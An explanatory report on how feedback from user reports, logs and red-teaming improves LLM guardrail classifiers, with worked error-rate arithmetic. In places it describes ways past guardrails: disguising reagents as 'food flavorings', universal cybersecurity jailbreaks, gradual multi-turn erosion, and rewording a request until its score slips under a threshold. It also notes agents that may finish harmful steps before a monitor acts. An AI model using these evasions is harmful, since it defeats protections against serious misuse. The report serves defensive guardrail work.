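# User Reports, System Logs and Security-Team Findings as Feedback for LLM Guardrails

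## What is an LLM guardrail, and what can feedback change in it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt; chatbots and coding assistants run on LLMs. An LLM guardrail is a filter that checks the requests going into the model and the answers coming out, and allows, blocks, reroutes or flags each one. Model developers use guardrails mainly to withhold help with serious harm, such as attacking computer systems or making biological weapons. Businesses that build on those models often add their own filters for personal data, abuse or medical advice. Guardrails are separate from the training that teaches the model itself to decline some requests, so an operator can adjust them without retraining the model.

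Guardrails block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. Operators learn of these errors from user reports, system logs and security-team findings. Few studies compare these kinds of feedback, and some of the evidence on their value comes from older filtering problems such as spam, phishing and content moderation.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot why a login page rejects valid passwords. Before the chatbot answers, a classifier (a model that assigns text to a category such as harmful or benign) reads the request and returns a score. The content filter in Amazon's Bedrock service returns a severity score between 0.0 and 1.0 for each category, and the customer picks the threshold above which the guardrail acts (AWS documentation, *Example configurations, results, and scores*). Other guardrails are language models that reply "safe"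 or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for a local linguistic context, gets a score from such a model by taking the probability it assigned to the first word of its reply.

If the score stays below the threshold, the main model begins its answer, and an output check reads the text as it appears. Checking the request and the answer separately can miss some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to a classifier that had not read the request. The team, at Anthropic, replaced the input check with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. They compared the designs by red-teaming, an authorised attempt to make a system fail so that its owners can fix it. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities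 in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, a little under half the rate.

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute. The team therefore screened all traffic with a lighter classifier and passed only the suspicious traffic, about a tenth of the total, to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computing time but does not cause a refusal.

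OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar layering of checks. A fast topical classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower "safety reasoner" places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, further classifiers read the model's internal activations and can pause an answer partway through, and a separate check then blocks the answer or lets it resume. The topical classifier might well flag the question about the login page, and the safety reasoner might then let the answer pass.

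When a check fires, the system can block the text, mask part of it, such as a name or an email address, or only record the flag. It can also use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI did this for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex by routing high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2.

### What an operator can change

Feedback can change five parts of a guardrail: the written policy, the training examples, the threshold, the rules for particular users or contexts, and the action that follows a flag.

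The policy states what the guardrail should stop. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate safeguarded from allowed content, and added detailed exceptions for benign uses. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no figure for misses.

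Training examples can be wrong or too few even when the policy is sound. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested a classifier with no task-specific training on legitimate legal questions that contained alarming words, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime under a given article of law. The classifier wrongly flagged 85 of 238 questions, or 36%. No rule prohibited such questions, and the errors are consistent with a classifier that relies on keywords. The natural fix is to collect these mistakes and train on them. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this at IBM. The team ran a first self-harm detector over internal logs of conversations with language models, and annotators separated the correct flags from the false ones. The team then used the false ones as a "neutral" class when training the next version.

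The threshold is the cheapest part to change, since it is one number and needs no retraining.

The same score can lead to different results when rules vary by user and context. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and a looser one to vetted security researchers and life-science organisations. Rules can also depend on what else the text contains. DeLuca and colleagues separate their detectors from a "policy manager" that receives all the detectors' findings at once, so a policy can permit a person's name, permit mildly edgy language, and still block a sentence that combines a name with any detected hate.

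Feedback can also change what happens after a flag without changing the detection itself. Fable 5 at first restricted some help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic later made this safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Developers can also choose what happens when the filter is down. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a compact guardrail for Russian and English, notes that a pipeline that "fails open" lets everything through during an outage, while one that "fails closed" blocks everything.

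### Counting the errors

Judging whether any of these changes helped requires looking at error rates, which are easy to confuse with one another. Suppose a guardrail handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, is 0.1%. Suppose also that the guardrail has a recall of 95%, meaning it catches 95% of the harmful requests, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

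| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 (false positives) | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the guardrail blocks or flags; a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Precision is the share of blocked items that are in fact harmful, here 950 out of 10,940, or about 8.7%. More than nine blocks in ten hit someone who did nothing wrong, although the guardrail errs on only one harmless request in a hundred. The reason is that harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a small slice of the large group exceeds nearly the whole of the small group. In general:

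precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the same recall and false-positive rate on a test set that is half harmful, precision would be 99%. A laboratory figure for precision therefore does not carry over to live traffic. DeLuca and colleagues' self-harm detector had a precision of 96% on its test data, which mixed harmful and harmless text in comparable amounts. They then ran it on material that volunteers had submitted to InstructLab, an open project for improving language models, where self-harm content is rare. Precision dropped to between 30% and 38%, depending on the part of the submission. The false-positive rate had meanwhile improved, from 2% to about 0.2–0.3%. (Recall was 100%, but precision values of this kind fit counts as low as 3 correct flags out of 8, so the perfect score probably rests on a handful of cases.)

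Developers' reports also often include the flag rate or refusal rate, which is the share of all traffic on which the guardrail acts. In the example it is 1.09%. An operator can measure it without knowing which flags were right. Cunningham and colleagues used it to set thresholds, choosing the value that refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. When the base rate is low, the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate, but it provides no information about misses.

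### Why moving the threshold is a trade

The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. For example, a student's question about how a virus spreads and a would-be attacker's may both score near 0.6. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the guardrail will misclassify some requests of each kind, and moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If lowering the threshold in the example raises recall from 95% to 98% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, the guardrail catches 30 more harmful requests but blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, or 666 for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile for requests about nerve agents but not for mild profanity, since the choice depends on how much harm each type of error does.

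A threshold that looks right on one set of requests can also be wrong for another. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an empirical study of input filtering, found that prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of blatantly harmful requests, received much higher harmfulness scores on average than the unsafe prompts in the XSTest test set. A cut-off that stops nearly all the AdvBench prompts may therefore let through many of the unsafe XSTest prompts.

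Tuning the threshold may also bring little improvement. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that searching for the best single threshold across three development sets changed macro-F1, which balances precision and recall, by less than 0.001. Picking the ideal threshold for each set in hindsight added at most 0.003. The remaining errors came from requests the classifier ranked wrongly, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

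Better examples, a clearer policy or a better design can change the ranking itself, and then both errors can fall. Anthropic's systems are the best-documented case. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the company's chatbot. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built a year later flagged 0.05% of production traffic in shadow mode, in which a new guardrail runs on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. It was also the most robust system they evaluated. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack drew out answers to all eight test questions in detail comparable to that of an unprotected model. The two refusal figures come from different samples and methods, and the first represents only about 19 conversations, so the ratio between them is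 rough. Much of the gain also came from the new architecture, not from better training examples alone. Still, the later system combined fewer refusals with stronger protection, and moving a threshold could not have achieved both.

### Errors that the operator chose

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that the company knows are likely benign but blocks anyway. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic argues that a wide margin makes a harmful request less likely to slip through by looking slightly milder than it is. The margin also limits what an attacker can gain from a weak jailbreak. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and a weak one opens up only requests within the margin, where there is nothing very dangerous to obtain. For Fable 5, the company made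 the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and expected users to find it frustrating.

This affects how an operator should interpret feedback. Suppose that 7,000 of the 9,990 wrongly blocked requests in the example lie in the margin. Users who complain about these blocks are right that their requests were harmless, but the classifier did what its owners intended, so the complaints are objections to the policy. The other 2,990 blocks are classifier errors, though an outside observer can't tell them apart from the first group.

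The line itself can shift, because the width of the margin depends partly on how well the classifier distinguishes between requests. Anthropic could narrow its biology margin once the retrained classifier got better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. A policy change can also reduce the error count. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to a decision to let the newer model look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. That part of the improvement came from allowing requests that the old rules had blocked, so it did not require a better classifier.

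### The three kinds of feedback

A user report is any complaint, thumbs-down, appeal or form in which a user says that the guardrail erred. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the subscriber horiyuko157 wrote that the company had sent a warning about "cyber abuse" when the account had only handled ordinary web-page code. The user asked which request had triggered the warning and under which policy. Someone replied with a guess that building an HTML editor from scratch can resemble patterns of misuse, and pointed to the appeal form. The post describes what the user was trying to do, which no classifier score contains, but readers can't check that description or find the request in question. OpenAI asks for more detail in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, which tells users who are repeatedly blocked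 to send the exact message, the model, the time, a short description of the task and, if they have it, the request ID.

That ID leads to the system logs, also called telemetry, which automatically record requests, scores, actions and accounts. A sample record in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists the type as violence, the confidence as low, the filter strength as high, "detected" as true and the action as "none". At high strength the filter would normally block even a low-confidence match, but here the customer has switched on a detect mode that only reports, to see what the filter would have done. Records like this can cover all 1,000,000 requests in the example, including the 989,060 that passed. They can also include accounts. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI asks businesses to attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can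 respond to suspicious activity by limiting one person instead of the whole organisation. The AWS record has no field for whether the text was actually violent.

Security-team input includes findings from red-teaming, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), research into active threats, and incident reviews (structured accounts of what went wrong, why, and what should change). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a typical finding. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received the exact wording of the policy, the safety reasoner's chain of thought and live feedback on the classifiers' labels, none of which a real attacker would have. In every round they found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are techniques that work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each, and they often needed only hours. OpenAI reproduced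 the specific jailbreaks and put mitigations in place, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Such a finding shows engineers a particular way past the guardrail and how to reproduce it, but not how many of the 50 missed requests in the example, if any, got through that way.

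## What do user reports reveal, and how far can they be trusted?

User reports work well for finding false positives, because a blocked user knows what the request was for. They work poorly for finding misses, since users who receive harmful answers usually asked for them. How far an operator can trust the reports depends on which users complain and what their complaints contain.

### What the channels record

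The thumbs-down button is the easiest way for a user to report a problem, but also the least informative, because it records only that one person disliked one answer. OpenAI uses these votes to improve its systems, but a vote does not immediately lift any extra checks on the user's account. Those checks can run for a while on every request, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. A user may therefore vote against a delay on a harmless request when earlier requests triggered the checks, and the vote would lead engineers to examine the wrong request.

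In its guidance for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI asked users to type `/feedback` if they thought the company had wrongly rerouted a request to a weaker model. Users can give more detail, including the request ID, in a message to the support team. OpenAI asks them to describe the task without proprietary or sensitive data. Leaving out that data protects the user, but it can also remove the details that would show the work was legitimate. Businesses that use the models through OpenAI's API can lose access for seven days after suspicious activity, and OpenAI also directs those who need it back sooner to support.

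Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists a different channel for each penalty: an appeal form for banned users, an email address for users who dispute a warning, and a button that requests a review for members of a suspended organisation. All three channels concern accounts, so the reviewer has to work out which requests led to the penalty.

Someone who runs into a cybersecurity block gets a different form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, where people with legitimate work can apply for looser safeguards under a scheme for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists what applicants should have ready: proof of identity, details of any organisation they represent and a description of their security work. It does not list the blocked request. A complaint about a classifier therefore reaches the company as a personal application, and approval solves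 the applicant's problem without correcting the classifier for anyone else.

Users approved for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program have a better way to report mistaken blocks. If they are still blocked, Anthropic asks them to check that they are using the approved account and that the activity is not one it prohibits for everyone. They can then fill in a false-positive escalation form, and staff review the specific block (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). These reports ought to be more reliable than most, because the company has already vetted the sender and knows the purpose of the work.

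Some complaints never reach the company that runs the guardrail. Cursor is a code editor built on other companies' models. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on its forum, a user wrote that most of their prompts to Claude were blocked. Anthropic's form had referred them back to Cursor, where they could not find a form. A reply said Cursor was still working on this and would offer it to enterprise customers first.

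Other reports appear in public, where they can be rich in context but hard to act on. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a software engineer's attempt to have Claude look for security weaknesses in the engineer's own product. Claude found one that needed only a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped the work before Claude had fixed it. The engineer refused to apply for verification, objecting to the wait, the identity check and the data-retention terms, and fixed the flaw with the help of open-weight models such as GLM 5.3. The post explains the purpose of the work and why a customer left, which a thumbs-down could not. It does not give the blocked request or mention any report to Anthropic. Its claim that applicants forfeit any exemption from data retention is also partly wrong, because Anthropic lets organisations with an exemption for certain models keep it for internal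 use.

### Which errors go unreported

Users notice when a guardrail blocks them, but they seldom treat a miss, where it lets through something it should have stopped, as an error. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied the feedback that people give in passing, such as thanking the model or rephrasing a request, in WildChat and a second public collection of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than prompts picked at random. Liu and colleagues read through examples and found that users tended to praise the model when it did not refuse an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreak attempts in which the user encouraged the model to go further. An operator who took praise as a sign of a correct decision would therefore count some serious misses as successes. OpenAI's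 overly flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 is the best-known warning against optimising for approval.

Serious misuse mostly comes to light through means other than user reports. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a framework that combines proactive detection with reactive user reporting, and figures for one type of abuse suggest that detection finds far more. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), 12,614 came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier. Together these make up 97% of the total, so user reports can account for at most 3%. Few user reports can be expected because people who upload such material will not report themselves and nobody who would object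 is in the conversation.

When users can't see a safeguard, they report nothing or report something else. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News thread, a Codex subscriber described noticing in February 2026 that the assistant had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that the answers were coming from GPT-5.2. The subscriber could only guess at the cause, though OpenAI's cybersecurity rerouting fits the description. A passage quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, stated that the company planned to add rerouting notices to all its Codex products, so some users had none at that stage. Without the logs, the subscriber would probably have complained that the model had got worse, and engineers looking for guardrail errors would have had no reason to read the complaint.

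Most people don't report a block even when they can see it. The best figures on who does report come from research on phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study at a large company, in which 14,773 employees received simulated phishing emails during their normal work. The company gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious mail. Employees whose jobs involve frequent computer use reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, compared with 10% for infrequent users and under 8% for people who use one specialised program for repetitive tasks. This last group reported the least and was also the most likely to fall for phishing.

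Reporting was uneven between individuals too. Of the employees who reported anything, 90% sent six reports or fewer over the whole period, while a few sent far more. Guardrail reports are probably skewed in a similar way. A professional programmer runs into more blocks than an occasional user, is more likely to recognise one as a mistake, and knows what a request ID is. A student whose chemistry question is refused may rephrase it or give up without reporting the refusal.

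Verified-access programmes may change who reports wrongful blocks, though this is an inference, since neither company's description of its programme addresses the point. Security professionals have the most reason to complain about cybersecurity blocks, and the programmes exempt them from many of those blocks. Suppose that they account for 3,000 of the 9,990 wrongly blocked requests in the running example and report 5% of them, while everyone else reports 0.7%. The operator receives about 150 justified reports from the professionals and 49 from everyone else. If all the professionals then obtain verified access and their blocks stop, justified reports fall by three-quarters but wrongful blocks fall by only 30%, so the drop in reports would overstate the improvement.

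The effect is weaker in practice, because approved users still run into some blocks and Anthropic gives them a form to report them. Some professionals also refuse to apply, like the engineer who switched to GLM 5.3. An operator can limit the distortion by counting reports from verified and unverified users separately.

### How many complaints are justified?

In the running example, the guardrail blocks 9,990 harmless requests and 950 harmful ones. Suppose that users report 2% of the wrongful blocks and 5% of the rightful ones, since people with bad intentions may have a stronger motive to get a block lifted. The operator receives about 200 justified reports and 47 unjustified ones, so 81% of the 247 are justified. In general:

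share justified = (wrongful blocks × their reporting rate) / (wrongful blocks × their reporting rate + rightful blocks × their reporting rate)

Both reporting rates are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Wrongful blocks reported | Rightful blocks reported | Justified reports | Unjustified reports | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 200 | 19 | 91% |
| 2% | 5% | 200 | 47 | 81% |
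| 2% | 10% | 200 | 95 | 68% |
| 2% | 20% | 200 | 190 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 50 | 95 | 34% |

If users report wrongful and rightful blocks at the same rate, 91% of reports are justified, which matches the share of all blocks that are wrongful. Unjustified reports become the majority only when users report rightful blocks more than about 10.5 times as often as wrongful ones. At a low base rate, most complaints about blocks are therefore likely to be right, even if the worst users complain several times as often as the rest.

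User reports become much less reliable as the guardrail improves, even if users behave exactly as before. If the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and recall stays the same, the guardrail blocks only 999 harmless requests. If users report 2% of blocked harmless requests and 5% of blocked harmful ones, the operator now receives 20 justified reports and 47 unjustified ones, so only 30% of reports are justified. A team that learned to trust reports when its guardrail was crude should recheck how reliable they are after each large improvement.

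Many justified complaints also concern the safety margin, which accounts for 7,000 of the wrongful blocks in the example. If the users behind those blocks report at the same 2% rate, about 140 of the 200 justified reports are objections to the policy, as many complaints about Claude Fable 5 were. Only 60 of the 247 reports, or 24%, concern a mistake that better training on the existing policy could fix. The 140 policy objections are still useful because they show which legitimate requests the margin blocks and who is affected, but they should go to the people who write the policy.

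The number of reports is not enough to estimate the false-positive rate either. Two hundred justified reports could come from 9,990 wrongful blocks if users report 2% of them, or from about 2,000 if they report 10%. The 50 harmful requests that the guardrail let through may produce no reports.

### How accurate were reports when researchers checked them?

In the phishing study, 68% of reports were correct on average, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. The company's security staff and a second filter determined which reports were correct. These figures probably overstate the employees' accuracy, because they seem to include reports of the simulated emails, which were all phishing. Of the 7,191 reports about real mail, 3,531 concerned harmless messages, 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, and only 1,289, or 18%, concerned something worse. The gap between 18% and 68% is another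 effect of the base rate, because adding attacks to the mail makes any habit of reporting look more accurate.

The reports were still useful. During the last five months, employees sent 918 reports of real phishing. Lain and colleagues searched for similar messages and traced these reports to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Handling the reports took little work because the second filter dealt with most of them. Administrators decided only 689 cases in 15 months, about 1.5 a day, and overruled the filter in 50. A guardrail operator could copy this by running a slower, more thorough check on each reported request before a person looks at it.

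Users also reported quickly. About 10% of the reports on a simulated email arrived within 5 minutes of delivery, 20% within 15, and 30–40% within half an hour. When the same attack reaches many people, the first few reports are enough to raise the alarm. User reports might reveal a faulty guardrail update just as fast if it suddenly blocks thousands of ordinary requests, but they would take longer to reveal an error that affects only a handful of specialists.

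A reporter's record was of limited help in deciding whom to believe. More than 60% of reporters were right at least 80% of the time, and 22% were always wrong, but most of those who were always wrong had sent only one report. The most active tenth were only around 5% more accurate than average. Employees who were thanked for a correct report went on to report more, but the thanks may not be the cause, because people who report often are also more likely to send a correct report and be thanked.

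An employee who reports a phishing email that the company's filter missed is the target of that email, but the person who sees an LLM guardrail miss a harmful answer is usually the one who wanted it. The study's figures therefore apply best to cases where a user receives abusive or dangerous text without having asked for it. For complaints about blocks, the figures are mainly evidence that ordinary people can report quickly and keep reporting over a long period.

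### Appeals against bans

Published appeal counts can help check complaints about a model provider's own decisions, although the counts cover account bans, not single blocked requests. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), figures from later editions of that disclosure, and figures copied from the disclosure by *Public Data. Public Sources*, on the campaign site No AI Lockout. The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

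| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned | Overturned as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3% | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, a rate of 5.1%. So even users who lose an account appeal only 3–5% of the time. Many banned accounts may belong to spammers who just open another, in which case the rate among genuine customers would be higher. Still, a blocked request matters much less to a user than a lost account, so the 2% in the running example may be too high.

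In the example, 81% of reports were justified, but Anthropic reversed a far smaller share of appealed bans. Bans ought to be more accurate than blocks, because they can be based on repeated violations instead of one score. They also cover things that guardrails don't check for, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. A rejected appeal does not prove that the ban was right, because the company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal.

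The jump from 3.3% to 10.6% in 2026 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly as the number of bans rose almost eightfold, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The counts fit both explanations, so to tell them apart the company would have to re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

### What users say in the middle of a conversation

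Most dissatisfied users never open a form, but many tell the model that its answer was wrong. In 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback. Little of it concerned blocking. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the model's responses in the LMSYS dataset and under 1% in WildChat, and the rate was about the same whether the user's next message was negative, positive or neither. An operator who trained a guardrail on general dissatisfaction would therefore be training it mostly on complaints about poor answers. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini, which the team used for this, found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

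The team then tested whether the remarks could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained and had a stronger model write new answers, either from the original question alone or with the complaint as well. They then trained two smaller models on these answers. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more precise tasks, Vicuna's score fell from 27.97 to 23.38. Using the complaints also lowered the second model's WildBench score. A complaint often introduces a wish that was not in the question, and Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unstated wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less faithfully.

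In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argued in reply, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, that feedback works and that automatic evaluation hides the benefit. They damaged 2,000 good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of just the inactive ones. A model then tried to repair each answer with or without a simulated user comment. A large model fixed 95.6% with the comment and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. With 1,000 real conversations, the gains were 19 and 27 percentage points.

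The team next looked at the cases in which only the repair made with feedback had succeeded, and asked a strong language model which of the two answers was better. With real conversations, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the large model's repairs and 54% for the small model's. These results need some caution, because a human annotator and the automatic check of whether an answer was fixed agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the damaged answers, agreement was good (0.81), and the same bias appeared in a milder form.

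The finding about judges is relevant to how operators triage complaints, although neither study tested guardrails. A language model that screens user reports may dismiss the valuable ones, in which the user provides information the model lacks. Operators could check for this by having staff review a sample of the dismissed reports and measuring how often they disagree with the model.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model decide which complaints should apply to every user with the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it is not vegan has a fair point, but that does not make the recipe wrong for everyone else. Guardrail reports have the same ambiguity. A penetration tester with written permission to attack a client's network may be right that a guardrail should not have blocked their request. The correct response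 may then be to add a rule for verified testers and leave the general threshold unchanged.

### Turning a few unreliable reports into rules

An operator with a few hundred reports, some of them wrong, needs to learn from them without overreacting to any one. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), from Google and Seoul National University, proposes a method that leaves the guardrail model unchanged and gives it a growing memory of written rules. At the end of each day, a stronger language model turns the newly reported mistakes into rules. When a request arrives, the system finds the rules closest to it in meaning and adds up to four of them to the guardrail's prompt.

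Broad rules let one report influence many later decisions. One such rule allows even people in confidential roles to share general or public information. Because broad rules can also cover cases they shouldn't, the system groups similar past cases and looks for groups that contain both requests it should have allowed and requests it should have refused. It then writes narrower local rules for those groups. For example, a worker may share information with a colleague for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details that the colleague doesn't need to know. The guardrail receives each local rule with the number of cases for and against it.

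The system uses a broad rule only after enough evidence supports it. Let θ be the probability that the rule gives the right decision on a new case. At the start, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is treated as equally likely. After s confirmations and c contradictions, θ follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + c, which narrows as evidence builds up. The system uses the rule only if the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability, is at least 0.55.

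For a rule without contradictions, the probability that θ lies below some value x is x raised to the power s + 1. Setting this equal to the chosen quantile q gives:

lower bound = q^(1/(s + 1))

| Confirmations, no contradictions | Lower bound at the 5% quantile | Lower bound at the 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

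Every rule in the table has been right every time so far, so a method based only on past accuracy would treat them all alike. With the 5% quantile, a rule needs five confirmations to come into use, because four leave it just short of 0.55. A single contradiction raises the requirement to seven confirmations. With the more lenient 10% quantile, three confirmations with no contradictions would be enough.

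Kim and colleagues tested the method on two sets of privacy questions and one of harmful tasks for AI agents. They measured macro-F1 on cases the system never learned from. To imitate unreliable users, they flipped some of the reported labels at random. The scores below are averages over the three sets for one guardrail model, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

| Method | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
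|---|---|---|---|
| No learning from reports | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieving similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When a fifth of the labels were wrong, LiSA's score fell by 0.045. The score of ReasoningBank, its strongest rival under correct labels, fell by 0.079. Storing individual cases was less effective at first, but wrong labels did less harm than with broad rules alone, because a wrong label on one case affects only similar requests.

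With correct labels, removing LiSA's local rules lowered its score to 0.931, while removing its evidence requirement barely changed the average. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA without the evidence requirement scored 0.854, slightly below ReasoningBank. Requiring high past accuracy instead of a high lower bound brought the score to 0.883. Most of the protection against wrong reports therefore came from counting how much evidence each rule had.

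The evidence counts can overstate the support for a rule. The system puts all of a day's reported mistakes in one group and draws up to three broad rules from it. Each new rule starts with one confirmation for every report in the group whose corrected label matches the rule's, even if the report concerns an unrelated situation. On a day with many mistakes, a rule could therefore collect its five confirmations even if fewer than five users had met the problem it describes. In live use, coordinated users could also supply the confirmations on purpose.

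The deployment was also simulated, with 50 or 60 cases a day for five or ten days. The system received feedback on every error the guardrail made, whether a miss or a wrongful block, and only on errors. Real operators hear about perhaps 2% of wrongful blocks and almost no misses, and they also hear from people the guardrail was right to block.

This last group makes real errors more one-sided than the simulated ones. In the running example, 19% of the reports are unjustified, close to the 20% that LiSA withstood. But random flips push some rules towards allowing too much and others towards refusing too much, whereas all 47 unjustified complaints push towards allowing too much. LiSA lets an operator demand more evidence for rules that allow requests than for rules that refuse them, which could help. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this works, because most surviving rules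 in their short simulations soon had high confidence, and changing the threshold made little difference.

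## What do system logs show, and what do they miss?

Users report almost none of the harmful requests that a guardrail lets through, but system logs include them. In the running example, the logs contain records of all 50 misses. They also contain records of the 989,010 harmless requests that passed, and the two kinds of record look alike. Most of the work of learning from logs is therefore deciding which records someone should read.

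### What a useful record contains

Each log record needs the guardrail's score, the threshold in force, the action that followed, and the versions of the classifier and the policy. If blocks double on the day an operator begins moving users to a new classifier, engineers can use the recorded versions to compare the old and new classifiers on that day's traffic. Without the versions, they can't tell whether the new classifier is stricter or attacks have increased.

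Reviewers also need to see the earlier messages and the answer along with the request. Someone who saw only the answer would miss the "food flavorings" trick, for example. The account's history and later behaviour help too. The first record may look the same whether a person gives up after one block or sends thirty rewordings in ten minutes. Neither sequence proves intent by itself, since a frustrated student may also try several wordings.

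The action field in a log can record what the system attempted rather than what happened. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as moving data or deleting files. When the monitor finds a possible problem, the customer can retrieve an alert with the type of concern, sometimes a reason, and the IDs of the request and response. One field shows whether OpenAI registered a block, but the agent may have continued even when the value is "true". The monitor also runs while the agent works, so the agent may already have finished the harmful step. OpenAI tells customers to check their own records of the task and warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

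### How records become an attack pattern

Some misuse becomes visible only when an analyst compares several records. If a guardrail has a threshold of 0.6 and a user's successive requests score 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55, all four pass even though the scores are climbing. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) summarises red-teaming research showing that long conversations can erode a model's safety limits by gradually shifting the context. A rule that looks at the whole session could flag the climb before any single request crosses the threshold. It would also flag a nurse who asks increasingly specific questions about overdoses, so a closer look is a more sensible response than an automatic ban.

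Logs can also show repeated, near-identical attempts. When an attacker changes a few words at a time, the scores may fall from 0.90 to 0.82, 0.71 and finally 0.58, at which point the request passes. The last record looks unremarkable on its own, but together the four records are one of the best leads in the log, because they probably show a miss and the edits that caused it.
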